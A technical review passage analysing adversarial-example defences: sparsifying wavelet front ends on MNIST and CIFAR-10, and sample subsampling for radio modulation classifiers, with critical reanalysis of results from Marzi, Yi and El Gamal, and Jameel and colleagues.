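Without the front end, the best perturbation changes each input number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_N|). Marzi and colleagues treat the weights as independent random numbers with a mean and median of zero. If the average absolute weight is a, the shift is close to εaN for large N. Many tiny changes therefore add up to a large shift in the score, and longer inputs are more vulnerable.

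The front end lets through only the part of the perturbation that lies along the K kept patterns. An attacker who knows the weights but ignores the front end still sends ε sgn(w), where sgn(w) is the list of the weights' signs. The shift becomes

ε |Σₖ (ψₖ · sgn(w)) (ψₖ · w)|,

where ψₖ is a kept pattern and the sum has K terms. Each term averages exactly a. When the signs multiply their own weights, they give absolute values, while the products of different weights and signs cancel on average. The variance of the sum grows only in proportion to K, so for large K the total stays close to Ka. The shift is thus about εaK instead of εaN, a reduction by the factor K/N.

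An informed attacker computes the projection of w onto the kept patterns and follows the signs of that projection instead. The shift is then at most

ε Σₖ |ψₖ · w| ‖ψₖ‖₁.

The typical size of the first factor in each term does not grow with N. The second factor is the pattern's L1 norm, which Marzi and colleagues assume grows no faster than log N. If the entries of the patterns and the weights also stay bounded, then with probability approaching 1 as N grows, the reduction factor is O(K polylog(N)/N), meaning at most a constant times K/N times some power of log N.

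Wavelets, which are short, localised ripples, are preferable to waves that run through the whole signal because of the condition on the L1 norm. A wave spread evenly over N positions has entries of about 1/√N and an L1 norm of about √N, so the bound becomes K/√N. For an image of 784 pixels with 16 coefficients kept, K/N is 2 per cent but K/√N is 57 per cent, ignoring constants.

For a trained classifier, the theorem's least realistic assumption is that the weights are random. Training fits the weights to the signals, so they may align more closely with the kept patterns than random weights would. If w consisted entirely of the kept patterns, the projection would leave it unchanged and would not weaken an informed attacker at all. This is unlikely because different images use different patterns, but the theorem does not quantify the protection for trained weights.

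The benefit again depends on the choice of norm. With random weights and an energy limit, an informed attacker could cause a shift proportional to √K instead of √N, by the same algebra as in the 128-sample example. Keeping 2 per cent of the coefficients would then reduce the shift to about 14 per cent of its old value, not to 2 per cent. Energy is the natural limit for a jammer, so designers of radio receivers should expect the smaller benefit.

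### Raw time samples

Keeping a subset of time samples is also a selection in an orthonormal basis. Each basis vector is 1 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, so its L1 norm is 1, the smallest possible for a unit vector. With random weights and an L∞ limit on the perturbation, keeping K of the N samples reduces the shift in the score to about K/N of its original size.

The theorem does not carry over to radio signals, however, because they are not sparse in time. A phase-modulated carrier has nearly the same amplitude throughout, so the discarded samples are about as large as the kept ones, and discarding them also removes their share of the margin. In the 128-sample example, the shift and the margin both halve, so the defence gains nothing. A learned index set could do better if it found positions that contribute more than their share of the margin, but the theorem does not show that the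 data contain such positions.

Ranking time samples by magnitude can also make the selection unstable. The condition for an unchanged selection assumes that the discarded coefficients are zero, but discarded time samples may be nearly as large as the kept ones, so even a small perturbation can change which samples are kept. A fixed index set avoids this problem but still loses margin.

The closer analogue in radio is a filter. A signal sampled at six times the Nyquist rate occupies about a sixth of the available frequencies, and a filter that passes only those frequencies removes any perturbation outside them while keeping nearly all of the signal. Taking every fourth sample without such a filter does not reliably remove these perturbations, because aliasing can fold them into the frequencies the signal occupies.

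### Tests on digits and photographs

Marzi and colleagues tested the front end on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s. They retrained the classifier on images reduced to 2 per cent of their wavelet coefficients. The attacker could change each pixel by an eighth of the full brightness range.

| Attack | No front end | Front end |
|---|---|---|
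| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Attacker ignores the front end | 0% | 97.31% |
| Attacker knows the front end | 0% | 94.62% |

Both attackers knew the classifier's weights, so poor transfer from a surrogate cannot explain the result. The images come close to meeting the sparsity condition, since the classifier loses no accuracy when the front end discards 98 per cent of the coefficients. However, the attack that accounts for the front end is optimal only if the set of kept coefficients does not change. When the front end kept more coefficients, this attack did less damage than the one that ignored the front end, because its perturbation caused the front end to discard coefficients it was targeting.

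The same four researchers extended the idea to neural networks. Many networks are built from units that pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, the network's scores are linear in its input, and the earlier argument applies. A perturbation that switches many units on or off shifts the scores further, and the K/N result does not bound this additional shift.

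*Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) reports that a four-layer network classifying all ten digits was 84.04 per cent accurate with the front end under the worst attack tested, against 8.87 per cent without it. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. The group's longer paper, *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018), lowered the limit to a fifth of the range but used stronger attacks. Accuracy with the front end was about 75 per cent when the attack took repeated gradient steps from a single starting point, and 61.04 per cent when it used 100 random starting points. The wavelet and the number of coefficients also differed slightly between the papers, but the stronger attacks clearly account for much of the fall from 84 per cent.

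These attacks were adaptive. Selecting the largest coefficients is not a smooth operation, so the researchers tried three ways of obtaining a gradient. Accuracy was 64.62 per cent when the attack treated the front end as if it changed nothing, and 65.48 per cent when it used the projection onto the currently selected coefficients. The most damaging attack recomputed the selection 20 times within each step to follow changes in it, and produced the 61.04 per cent figure.

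They also ran the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, which reduced accuracy to 0.92 per cent, but in 94.18 per cent of cases the perturbed image exceeded the L∞ limit. This attack minimises the energy of the perturbation but sets no fixed limit on it, so it can be expected to succeed eventually against almost any classifier. A fair comparison would compare the energy the attack needed with and without the front end.

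A later version of *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* compares the method with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked examples. It also adds experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Defence | Digits, no attack | Digits, attacked | Photographs, no attack | Photographs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 5.12% | 91.11% | 11.32% |
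| Front end | 98.97% | 61.04% | 62.30% | 39.60% |
| Adversarial training | 99.20% | 92.95% | 88.63% | 66.82% |

On the photographs, where the sparsity assumption fails, the front end kept 3.5 per cent of the brightness coefficients and 1 per cent of the colour coefficients, and accuracy without an attack fell by almost 29 points. A milder front end combined with adversarial training reached 67.21 per cent accuracy under attack, only 0.4 points more than adversarial training alone. On the digits, a larger perturbation limit reduced the front end's accuracy to 13.15 per cent, while adversarial training still gave 90.57 per cent. The researchers conclude that sparse projections alone are not enough against large perturbations.

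### Later adaptive tests

Only the designers of the wavelet front end appear to have published adaptive tests of it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) independently tests a close relative, the robust sparse Fourier transform, which keeps the largest coefficients in a basis of cosine waves. The transform's designers intended it to resist attacks that change a small number of pixels, and claimed more than 75 per cent accuracy on MNIST with 55 pixels changed. Their evidence was that perturbations computed against an undefended classifier stopped working after the transform.

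The outside test computed gradients through the transform and the classifier as a single function. A standard L0 attack then succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, against 15 for a classifier with no defence. The transform had protected the classifier only because the attacker did not know about it. This does not contradict Marzi and colleagues' theorem, which concerns an L∞ limit and localised patterns, but it shows that a test with an uninformed attacker is weak evidence of robustness.

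A similar caution applies to *Subspace Defense* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which studied language models' internal features. It found that clean signals and perturbations each occupy a few directions, with little overlap between them. Projecting the features onto the clean directions improved accuracy under attack. A defence that works by discarding needs this small overlap, but the finding describes the perturbations that a particular attack produced. An attacker who knew the defence would search for perturbations within the directions it keeps.

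A perturbation can still alter the values of the coefficients that a sparse front end keeps. *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a later design from the same laboratory as the wavelet front end. For each small patch of an image, the front end keeps the 15 largest coefficients, sets any of these below a threshold to zero, and replaces the rest with their signs, scaled by a fixed amount for each pattern. A small perturbation can then affect the classifier only by pushing a coefficient across the threshold or by changing which 15 the front end selects.

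On CIFAR-10, this design kept 85.45 per cent accuracy without an attack and 37.33 per cent under an adaptive L∞ attack. Adversarial training on the same network gave 79.41 and 43.27 per cent. Under an L2 limit, the design did better than adversarial training, with 60.47 per cent against 52.09. The attack passed gradients through the 30 largest coefficients instead of only the 15 selected, so that it could find others worth bringing into the selection.

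The number of random restarts had the largest effect on these results. In versions that kept only one or two coefficients per patch, increasing the restarts from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Bakiskan and colleagues used 100 restarts for their main L∞ and L2 results, and a longer search might have lowered those accuracies further.

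## The 2021 experiment: attackers who know or guess the selection

Yi and El Gamal ran the earlier of the two radio experiments that included attackers. They asked which subsampler a receiver should use, and which one an attacker should assume the receiver uses, when neither side can be sure of the other's choice.

### Fifteen classifiers and two attackers

The experiment used 1,200,000 examples from RadioML2016.10b, at SNRs from −20 to 18 dB, half for training and half for testing. The receiver kept 64, 32 or 16 of each example's 128 samples. It selected them with the uniform subsampler, with a single ranker (CNN, CLDNN or ResNet) or with the holistic subsampler, which merges the three rankings. Each of the fifteen combinations of subsampler and size had its own victim classifier, a ResNet trained only on the selected samples.

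The attack is the untargeted L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which pushes each example towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. Yi and El Gamal set the perturbation's power equal to the noise power, which makes the attacker much stronger on noisy signals. The perturbation has 1.6 per cent of the signal's power at a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 dB, but a hundred times the signal's power at −20 dB. They computed the perturbations from the test examples, so the attacker knows each signal exactly, including its noise.

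Both attackers work on a surrogate classifier. The informed attacker trains it on the same sample positions as the victim, while the guessing attacker trains it on positions from another subsampler. For the guessing attacker, Yi and El Gamal average the victim's accuracy over only the four wrong guesses. An attacker who picked one of the five subsamplers at random would be right a fifth of the time, and the uniform classifier with 64 samples would then score 48.7 per cent, not the 52.1 in the table below.

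These are the accuracies of the fifteen classifiers, in per cent:

| Samples kept | Attacker | Uniform | Holistic | ResNet | CLDNN | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | none | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 56.3 |
| 64 | guessing | 52.1 | 44.4 | 46.6 | 45.4 | 45.7 |
| 64 | informed | 34.9 | 33.6 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 29.9 |
| 32 | none | 52.3 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 50.8 |
| 32 | guessing | 49.3 | 43.6 | 46.1 | 44.1 | 43.1 |
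| 32 | informed | 35.0 | 28.4 | 29.7 | 28.7 | 29.9 |
| 16 | none | 45.2 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 43.0 | 44.5 |
| 16 | guessing | 44.0 | 39.5 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| 16 | informed | 29.2 | 25.7 | 27.4 | 26.5 | 24.6 |

The accuracy figures are low even without an attack because they are averages over all twenty SNR levels, eleven of which are at or below 0 dB. Averaging also means that an attack that lowered accuracy by 40 points at each of the nine levels above 0 dB, and had no effect at the others, would lower the average by only 18 points.

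An attacker who knows the selection does much more damage than one who guesses it. With 64 samples and uniform selection, the guessing attacker lowers the receiver's accuracy by 7.2 points and the informed attacker lowers it by 24.4. With 16 samples, the guessing attacker reduces accuracy by only 2.7 per cent, while the informed attacker reduces it by 35.4 per cent.

### Why a wrong guess does so little

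A surrogate that receives 16 samples has no gradient for the other 112, so the perturbation presumably falls only on the guessed positions. The damage then depends on how many of these the receiver keeps. Yi and El Gamal do not report the overlaps, but two unrelated lists of k positions out of 128 share k²/128 on average, which is 32 positions for k = 64, 8 for k = 32 and 2 for k = 16. A wrong guess at the lowest rate would therefore leave about 14 of the receiver's 16 samples unperturbed.

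A rough calculation shows how weak such an attack is. Suppose a jammer knows nothing about the classifier and broadcasts plain noise at the same power as the background noise. This lowers the SNR by 3 dB, or one and a half of the dataset's 2 dB steps. If accuracy climbs from 10 per cent at −20 dB to 90 per cent at 18 dB and is nearly flat at both ends, the average over the twenty levels falls by

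1.5 × (90 − 10)/20 = 6 points.

The guessing attacker lowered the uniform classifier's accuracy by 7.2 points with 64 samples, but by only 3.0 with 32 and 1.2 with 16. Even if accuracy with 16 samples peaked at 70 per cent, plain noise would lower it by about 4.5 points. The noise jammer may use more energy in total because it transmits throughout the example, but an attacker with enough energy would do better with plain noise than with a computed perturbation on the wrong samples. Yi and El Gamal write that the guessing attack has no noticeable effect at a rate of 1/8. This is true of uniform selection, but the attacker's poor choice of attack explains it as much as any strength of the receiver.

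This is less true of the learned subsamplers. At 16 samples, the holistic classifier lost 12.0 per cent of its accuracy to wrong guesses and the CNN-ranked classifier lost 11.2 per cent. The holistic classifier lost the largest share of its accuracy to wrong guesses at all three rates. This may be because its subsampler draws its positions from the rankers' lists and so probably shares many positions with each of them. A perturbation aimed at any one ranker's list would then hit those shared positions too.

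### Uniform selection as the best defence

Yi and El Gamal conclude that the uniform subsampler is the best choice for a receiver that does not know what the attacker will assume. Their data support this, since it has the highest accuracy in all nine rows of the table, but the reason for its lead varies with the number of samples. With 64 samples, the informed attacker removes 41.1 per cent of the uniform classifier's accuracy and 41.0 per cent of the holistic classifier's, so the uniform classifier stays ahead only because it was more accurate before the attack. With 32 samples, uniform selection seems harder to attack, losing 33.2 per cent of its accuracy while the learned subsamplers lose between 41.3 and 44.9 per cent. With 16 samples the gap narrows again, with a loss of 35.4 per cent for uniform selection and 38.4 per cent for the best learned subsampler.

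Some of the margins are small. Without an attack, uniform selection leads the next best subsampler by 0.3 points at both 32 and 16 samples. The test set has 600,000 examples, so the sampling error is smaller than that. But retraining the same network from different random weights can also change its accuracy, and Yi and El Gamal report only one figure for each combination, with no measure of spread.

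The paper also suggests that using fewer samples could save computation, because under attack a receiver with 32 samples does about as well as one with 64. Against the informed attacker, this holds for uniform selection (35.0 and 34.9 per cent) and for the CNN ranking (29.9 per cent for both). The other three methods lose between 3.3 and 5.2 points with half the samples. The comparison also depends on how the perturbation's power is counted, which the paper does not specify. If the power is an average over the samples that the surrogate receives, the attacker has half as much total energy against 32 samples as against 64, so equal accuracy does not mean equal robustness.

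Dropping to 16 samples is harder to justify. Wrong guesses do less harm there, but using so few samples lowers accuracy more than wrong guesses do at 64 samples. The uniform classifier with 64 samples still scores 52.1 per cent under the guessing attack, while the one with 16 samples scores 45.2 per cent without an attack.

### The attacker's best guess

To find the attacker's best assumption, Yi and El Gamal measured how much accuracy each guess removed, on average, from classifiers that used the other four subsamplers. The first figure in each cell below is their result, as a percentage of the accuracy without an attack. The second is a calculation from their results for a receiver that uses all five subsamplers equally often, so that one guess in five is right:

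| Attacker assumes | 64 samples | 32 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 19.4 / 23.7 | 18.5 / 23.8 | 8.1 / 15.0 |
| CNN | 19.2 / 24.7 | 15.4 / 20.6 | 14.5 / 20.5 |
| ResNet | 17.8 / 22.5 | 14.3 / 20.0 | 9.2 / 15.2 |
| CLDNN | 17.4 / 22.2 | 15.1 / 20.7 | 9.9 / 15.6 |
| Uniform | 17.0 / 21.8 | 11.6 / 15.9 | 9.1 / 14.4 |

They advise the attacker to assume the holistic subsampler at high rates and the CNN ranking at low ones, and they call uniform the least effective guess. But in their own figures for wrong guesses, the holistic subsampler is the least effective at 16 samples, followed by uniform, and the holistic and CNN guesses are practically tied at 64. When right guesses are also counted, uniform is the least effective at every rate, but the CNN ranking overtakes the holistic subsampler at 64 samples because the informed attack on the CNN-ranked classifier is the most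 damaging of the five.

Small differences in these averages deserve little weight. The results by defender and the results by attacker average the same twenty wrong pairings, so their overall means should agree. They are close at 64 samples (17.9 and 18.2 per cent) but further apart at 32 samples (12.1 and 15.0) and 16 samples (8.2 and 10.2). The results by attacker may average the percentage losses at each SNR level instead of taking the loss in average accuracy, but the paper does not mention a difference in method.

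A larger problem with advising both sides is that a receiver that follows the paper will use uniform selection, and an attacker who has read the same paper will expect it. Suppose the attacker thinks the receiver uses uniform selection with probability p and otherwise picks one of the four learned subsamplers at random, and that any wrong guess removes the average 12.2 per cent of the uniform classifier's accuracy. With 64 samples, assuming uniform selection then removes 41.1p + 17.0(1 − p) per cent of the receiver's accuracy on average, and assuming the CNN ranking removes 12.2p + 27.9(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.27. Uniform selection therefore goes from the least effective guess to the most effective once the attacker puts its probability above roughly a quarter.

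### Varying the selection

Yi and El Gamal recognise part of this problem and suggest that the receiver occasionally switch subsamplers to keep the attacker unsure. In their figures, a receiver that always uses uniform selection with 64 samples scores 34.9 per cent against an attacker who knows this. One that picks among the five subsamplers at random each time would score an estimated 44.0 per cent against an attacker who also guesses at random. Its accuracy when nobody attacks would be 2.3 points lower, since the learned subsamplers are less accurate. The receiver also needs a classifier for each subsampler. Training one took 864 seconds with 64 samples, so training five would use up the computing time that subsampling was meant to save.

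The estimate assumes that the attacker targets only one guessed subsampler. Since all five subsamplers are known, an attacker could train a surrogate for each and compute a single perturbation that lowers the accuracy of all five. The perturbation would have to spread its energy over more positions, but most of that energy would no longer be wasted. Yi and El Gamal did not try this attack, so their results cannot show how much protection varying the selection would give.

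The 2021 experiment also did not test switching between the odd and even positions, which a receiver could do at a rate of 1/2. The two sets don't overlap, and because both are uniform, the receiver should keep the higher accuracy that uniform selection has without an attack. An attacker who expected the switch could spread the perturbation over all 128 samples, but in the linear example this is weaker than concentrating it on the half the receiver uses.

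### Limits of the attack

These results do not show that subsampling is itself a defence, because the paper's tables include no classifier that receives all 128 samples. Such a classifier might have scored below 34.9 per cent against the informed attacker, or well above it. Jameel and colleagues added that comparison three years later, and in their experiment the ResNet ranking, not uniform selection, was the most robust. Although Yi and El Gamal are among its authors, the 2024 paper does not cite the 2021 experiment, and it describes itself as the first demonstration, to its authors' knowledge, that data-driven subsampling gives robustness.

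The informed attack is also weaker than it could be, because it relies on transfer from the surrogate. The search can stop once a wrong class scores as high as the correct one on the surrogate. The victim's boundary between the classes is slightly different, so a perturbation that only just crosses the surrogate's boundary may not cross the victim's. Scaling the perturbation up to the full noise power would help, but the paper reports only that the power was limited to this level, not how. An attacker with the victim's weights would avoid this problem and would probably reduce accuracy below the figures in the table.

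If the program used softmax probabilities in the loss, as the paper's wording implies, this might distort the comparison between subsamplers. When a network gives the true class a probability of 0.9999, small changes to the input hardly change the probabilities, and the attack makes little progress. More accurate classifiers are often more confident, so using probabilities could protect the uniform classifiers more than the others.

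### Training on two noise levels

Yi and El Gamal repeated the informed attack on classifiers trained only on examples at 0 and 18 dB, the pair that Ramjee and colleagues had found best for a ResNet in 2019. With 64 samples, this cut the training time from 864 to 170 seconds. They report that at mild subsampling rates the shorter training need not reduce accuracy under attack. This held in three of the fifteen combinations. With 64 samples, accuracy rose from 42.9 to 44.7 per cent for the CNN ranking and from 48.4 to 52.2 per cent for the ResNet ranking, and with 32 samples it stayed at 43.7 per cent for the ResNet ranking. Accuracy fell in the other twelve, by as much as 9.3 points.

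The 52.2 per cent is higher than any result for uniform selection in this comparison, which weakens the claim that uniform is always the best choice. However, the paper does not report whether the attacker's surrogate was also trained on only two SNR levels. If the surrogate was trained on all twenty, the perturbations may have transferred poorly to the victim.

For the uniform classifier with 64 samples and ordinary training, the comparison gives an accuracy of 51.0 per cent under the informed attack, but the main results give 34.9. The paper does not explain the difference. All fifteen figures in the comparison are 1.43 to 1.50 times their counterparts in the main results, and the subsamplers keep almost the same order. This would make sense if the comparison covered only the clearer signals. If it averages accuracy over the ten levels from 0 to 18 dB, for example, accuracy at the other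 ten must average between 13 and 19 per cent, which is plausible for very noisy signals under attack. The uniform classifier would then be right about half the time under the informed attack on signals at or above 0 dB.

### The clash with the earlier clean results

Uniform selection leads even without an attack, beating the holistic subsampler by 2.4 points at 64 samples, 0.8 at 32 and 0.3 at 16. Ramjee and colleagues had found the opposite in their paper on learned selection, with learned selection ahead of uniform at every rate and SNR on what both papers call the same dataset. Yi and El Gamal cite that paper for the details of their subsamplers but do not comment on the reversal, so any explanation is conjecture.

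The most likely explanation is that Yi and El Gamal used one index set for all SNR levels instead of a separate set for each, a change that lowered accuracy when Ramjee and colleagues tried it. Yi and El Gamal do not mention separate sets, and they name the effect of SNR knowledge as a subject for future work, which suggests that they did not use it in this experiment. But Ramjee and colleagues did not compare their single set with uniform selection, so nobody has shown that this change alone would make learned selection less accurate than uniform selection.

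Yi and El Gamal do not mention using ε-greedy search, but its absence would be a poor explanation, because Ramjee and colleagues' holistic subsampler beat uniform selection without it at 16 samples or more.

The amount of training data may have mattered more. Ramjee and colleagues describe a dataset of 160,000 examples, while the attack experiment used 1,200,000. The larger number is the size of the public dataset, which has 6,000 examples for each modulation type at each SNR, according to *Learning of Time-Frequency Attention Mechanism for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2021). Either Ramjee and colleagues used a fraction of the data or their figure is wrong. If they used a fraction, Yi and El Gamal had 7.5 times as many training examples. More data reduces overfitting, as Ramjee and colleagues claimed their subsampler did. *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* credits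 the size of this dataset for a slight fall in confusion between 16-QAM and 64-QAM, compared with a smaller dataset from the same family. More data could therefore shrink the lead of learned selection, but it doesn't explain why uniform selection would overtake it.

Overlapping windows could favour uniform selection. Successive examples share 64 samples, so a random split can put one in the training set and its neighbour in the test set. A network might then classify the test example by recognising signal it was trained on. Because 64 is a multiple of 2, 4 and 8, a uniform subsampler keeps the same values from the shared stretch in both examples, while a learned list usually keeps different ones. But Ramjee and colleagues describe the same overlap in their data, so it could explain the reversal only if the two experiments split the examples differently.

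Alternatively, the earlier result may be the unusual one. *RadioLLM* (2025), which adapts a large language model to radio tasks, still confuses 16-QAM with 64-QAM and AM-DSB with WBFM on the same family of datasets, although subsampling had almost removed both confusions in the earlier tests. Both research groups announced the release of their code. Training Yi and El Gamal's classifiers without an attacker, once with a single list and once with twenty, would directly test the most likely explanation.

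## The 2024 experiment: does subsampling itself defend?

Three years after the first radio experiment, Jameel and colleagues tested a classifier that receives all 128 samples alongside classifiers that receive only some of them. They conclude that subsampling gives a classifier "inherent adversarial robustness", even when the attacker knows which samples the receiver keeps. Their figures support only the narrower claim that attacks reduce the subsampled classifier's accuracy by a smaller amount. In the one table that compares the two, the classifier with all the samples is at least as accurate under attack.

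### Data, classifier and rankers

The examples come from RML22, a newer generator of simulated radio signals. *BiLSTM and Attention-Based Modulation Classification of Realistic Wireless Signals* (2024) describes it as a remedy for errors and ad hoc parameter choices in the older RadioML data. RML22 applies channel and hardware distortions in the correct order and models the source material of analogue signals better. Jameel and colleagues generated 1,260,000 examples of ten modulation types, at 21 SNR levels from −20 to 20 dB. They used half of the examples for testing. Each signal passes through a Rayleigh fading channel, in which reflected copies of the wave overlap and make its strength vary randomly. The simulation also adds Doppler shift and errors in sampling rate, carrier frequency and phase.

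The classifier is a ResNet with four residual blocks. One of the three rankers has the same design, and another is the CLDNN. The third is the Complex-CNN, which replaces the plain CNN used in 2021 and whose layers treat I and Q as the real and imaginary parts of a complex number. The holistic subsampler merges the three rankings, and the uniform subsampler is again the fixed rule.

Jameel and colleagues also retrain each ranker after every position it chooses, with that sample set to zero throughout the training set. Choosing 64 positions therefore takes 64 training runs per ranker, or 192 for all three, whereas Ramjee and colleagues trained each ranker once. Retraining means that the ranker is no longer applied to signals with far more zeros than those it was trained on, though it is still never tested on the chosen samples alone. The description also implies a single list of positions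 for all SNR levels, so the receiver would not need to estimate the SNR.

### A hostile base station

The attacker in this experiment is a base station that intercepts the signal, changes it and retransmits it. It has to stop the original signal from reaching the receiver, which would otherwise get both. An attacker with this much control could simply send a different modulation, so a limit on the perturbation makes sense only if the attacker wants to stay unnoticed or to leave the message readable.

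The informed and guessing attackers have the same knowledge as their counterparts in 2021. A perturbation made once the receiver is in use can affect only the classifier, because the rankers have already run by then, although Jameel and colleagues describe attacking both.

The attack is the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent works poorly on the plain L∞ formula, because the norm penalises only the largest change. They replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold step by step. The 2024 paper does not mention this replacement. It also calls Z both a softmax function and a logit in the same sentence, so the doubt about the 2021 attack applies here too.

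The attack minimises the largest change, but Jameel and colleagues limit the perturbation by its power, which they set equal to the noise power. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 16 dB, this is 10^(−1.6), or about 2.5 per cent, of the signal's power. At 0 dB, the perturbation has the same power as the signal.

### Accuracy at 16 dB

The main comparison uses signals at 16 dB and the ResNet ranking with half the samples:

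| Samples received | No attack | Guessing attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 98.4% | – | 91.3% |
| 64, ResNet ranking | 94.2% | 91.06% | 88.4% |

The paper lists the 91.3 per cent under the guessing attack, but without subsampling there is no selection to guess, so the figure belongs with the informed attacker. The paper's claim that subsampling more than halves the drop in accuracy therefore compares a 3.14-point drop caused by an attacker who lacks a piece of information with a drop caused by one who has all of it. When both attackers are fully informed, accuracy drops by 7.1 points without subsampling and 5.8 with it.

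The paper gives the first of these drops as 6.74 per cent, which is the difference between 98.04 and 91.3, so the 98.4 may be a misprint for 98.04. The subsampled classifier has the smaller drop either way.

At 16 dB, though, the classifier with half the samples is no more accurate under attack than the one with all of them. Against the guessing attacker it is 0.24 points behind, a gap that sampling error alone could produce if the attack covered the whole test set, which has about 30,000 examples at this SNR. Against the informed attacker it is 2.9 points behind, which is well beyond sampling error. Discarding half the samples does make the receiver faster, which Jameel and colleagues also count in favour of subsampling.

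### Why the drop could shrink without any robustness

Some examples lie close to the boundary between two classes, and almost any disturbance will tip them over. Discarding half the samples is one such disturbance and a perturbation is another. Suppose that every example lost to subsampling is one that the attack would have tipped over anyway. Subsampling costs 4.2 points, so the attack on the subsampled classifier would find only

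7.1 − 4.2 = 2.9 points

of fragile examples left, and both classifiers would end up at 91.3 per cent. The guessing attacker's result, a drop of 3.14 points to 91.06 per cent, is almost exactly this. The informed attacker removes twice as much as the calculation allows, so against that attacker the subsampled classifier appears to lose examples that the full classifier would have kept.

The paper does not report which examples each classifier gets wrong, so this is only a possibility. It would be easy to check by attacking only the examples that both classifiers get right without an attack. If the subsampled classifier still got more of those right under attack, it would be more robust in a way that its lower starting accuracy could not explain.

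Jameel and colleagues also plot results from 0 to 20 dB and report that the drop is always largest without subsampling. This claim, too, is about the drop rather than accuracy under attack. The subsampled classifier might become the more accurate of the two at lower SNR, where the perturbation is stronger, and an older experiment gives some reason to expect this. In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) trained three copies of a network on inputs of 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, the longest input gave the highest accuracy. They then attacked with a single step along the sign of the gradient, using the networks' own weights. The longest input no longer gave the highest accuracy once the perturbation was less than 55 dB below the signal. At less than 15 dB below, the shortest input gave the highest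 accuracy and the longest gave the lowest.

That is a gain in accuracy under attack, which the 16 dB table does not show. But Flowers and colleagues used a shorter stretch of signal instead of subsampling it. They also held the perturbation's average power constant, so a shorter input received less total perturbation energy. The reversal may also come too late to be useful. On the older RadioML data, the same attack at 10 dB below the signal reduced a 128-sample classifier's accuracy to below chance.

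### Signs that the attack was weak

A classifier that still gets 91.3 per cent right under a fully informed attack is surprisingly robust. Sadeghi and Larsson's attack reduced their classifier's accuracy to zero with a perturbation at roughly the noise power. In the 2021 experiment, the informed attacker reduced accuracy by between a third and almost half. In 2024, the same kind of attacker reduced it by between 8.55 and 11.57 per cent, averaged over the clearer signals.

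The change of norm can account for some of this. An L∞ attack tends to change every number by the same amount, which is not the best use of limited power. The loss is modest: for a linear classifier with normally distributed weights, a perturbation that follows only the signs of the weights achieves √(2/π), or 80 per cent, of the shift that the same energy could produce. A poor surrogate could weaken the attack more. The 2024 paper assumes that its attacker has complete knowledge of the classifier but does not say whether the attack used the classifier's own weights. Computing the loss from probabilities instead of logits would weaken the attack further, and the new dataset may itself be harder to attack.

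A control with plain noise of the same power as the perturbation would have helped. The noise would lower the SNR from 16 to 13 dB, and the accuracy at 13 dB would show how much of the drop comes from the way the perturbation was computed and how much from its power alone. Flowers and colleagues ran such a control and found their perturbation more effective than noise even at 30 dB below the signal.

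If the attack was weak, both the individual figures and the comparison between classifiers are less reliable. A classifier may show only a small drop because the attack suits it badly, and a stronger attack could change the ranking.

### Five subsamplers compared

Jameel and colleagues then compared all five subsamplers, averaging over SNR levels from 0 to 20 dB and sample counts of 64, 32 and 16. The table shows what share of its accuracy each classifier lost. The last column is calculated from the other two.

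| Subsampler | Guessing attacker | Informed attacker | Informed loss ÷ guessing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 3.31% | 8.55% | 2.6 |
| Uniform | 3.92% | 11.57% | 3.0 |
| CLDNN | 4.84% | 9.77% | 2.0 |
| Complex-CNN | 4.86% | 11.5% | 2.4 |
| Holistic | 5.37% | 9.61% | 1.8 |

The ResNet ranking loses the least accuracy in both columns, and with half the samples it also has the highest accuracy with and without an attack. It is therefore a safer recommendation than uniform selection was in 2021. An attacker who reads this recommendation and expects the ResNet ranking becomes an informed attacker, but no other fixed choice in the table does better against an informed attacker.

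The ResNet ranking's lead over uniform selection under the guessing attack may not be real. If the attacker picks at random from all five subsamplers, one guess in five is right, and the loss from wrong guesses alone is (3.31 − 0.2 × 8.55)/0.8 = 2.0 per cent for the ResNet ranking. The same calculation gives 2.0 per cent for uniform selection.

The holistic subsampler again does worst against an attacker who guesses the selection, even though it draws on all three rankers. An attacker also gains less from learning its true selection than from learning any other subsampler's. The positions it shares with each ranker, which may have made it easy to hit in 2021, would explain both results. Merging may also hurt it if the ResNet ranking suits this classifier best, because the holistic list replaces some of that ranking's positions with ones that the other two rankers place higher.

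The ResNet ranking may suit the classifier because the two networks have the same design, and a ranker picks the positions on which its own kind of network depends. The ResNet may instead be a good ranker in general, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Repeating it with a CLDNN as the classifier would help. If the CLDNN ranking then did best, the practical advice would be to match the ranker to the classifier. A match is not enough on its own, because in 2021 a ResNet ranking for a ResNet classifier did worse than uniform selection.

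The table has no row for a classifier with all 128 samples, so the case for an inherent benefit rests on the ResNet ranking at a rate of 1/2, the best performer of the five. A rough estimate suggests that the benefit may not extend to the others. At 16 dB the informed attacker removes 6.2 per cent of the ResNet-ranked classifier's accuracy and 7.2 per cent of the full classifier's. If the ratio of uniform selection's loss to the ResNet ranking's is the same at 16 dB as in the averages, uniform selection loses 6.2 × 11.57/8.55 = 8.3 per cent, more than the full classifier. The estimate for the Complex-CNN ranking is also 8.3 per cent. An inherent benefit should appear with any reasonable selection, but the estimates for these two suggest that subsampling increases the loss.

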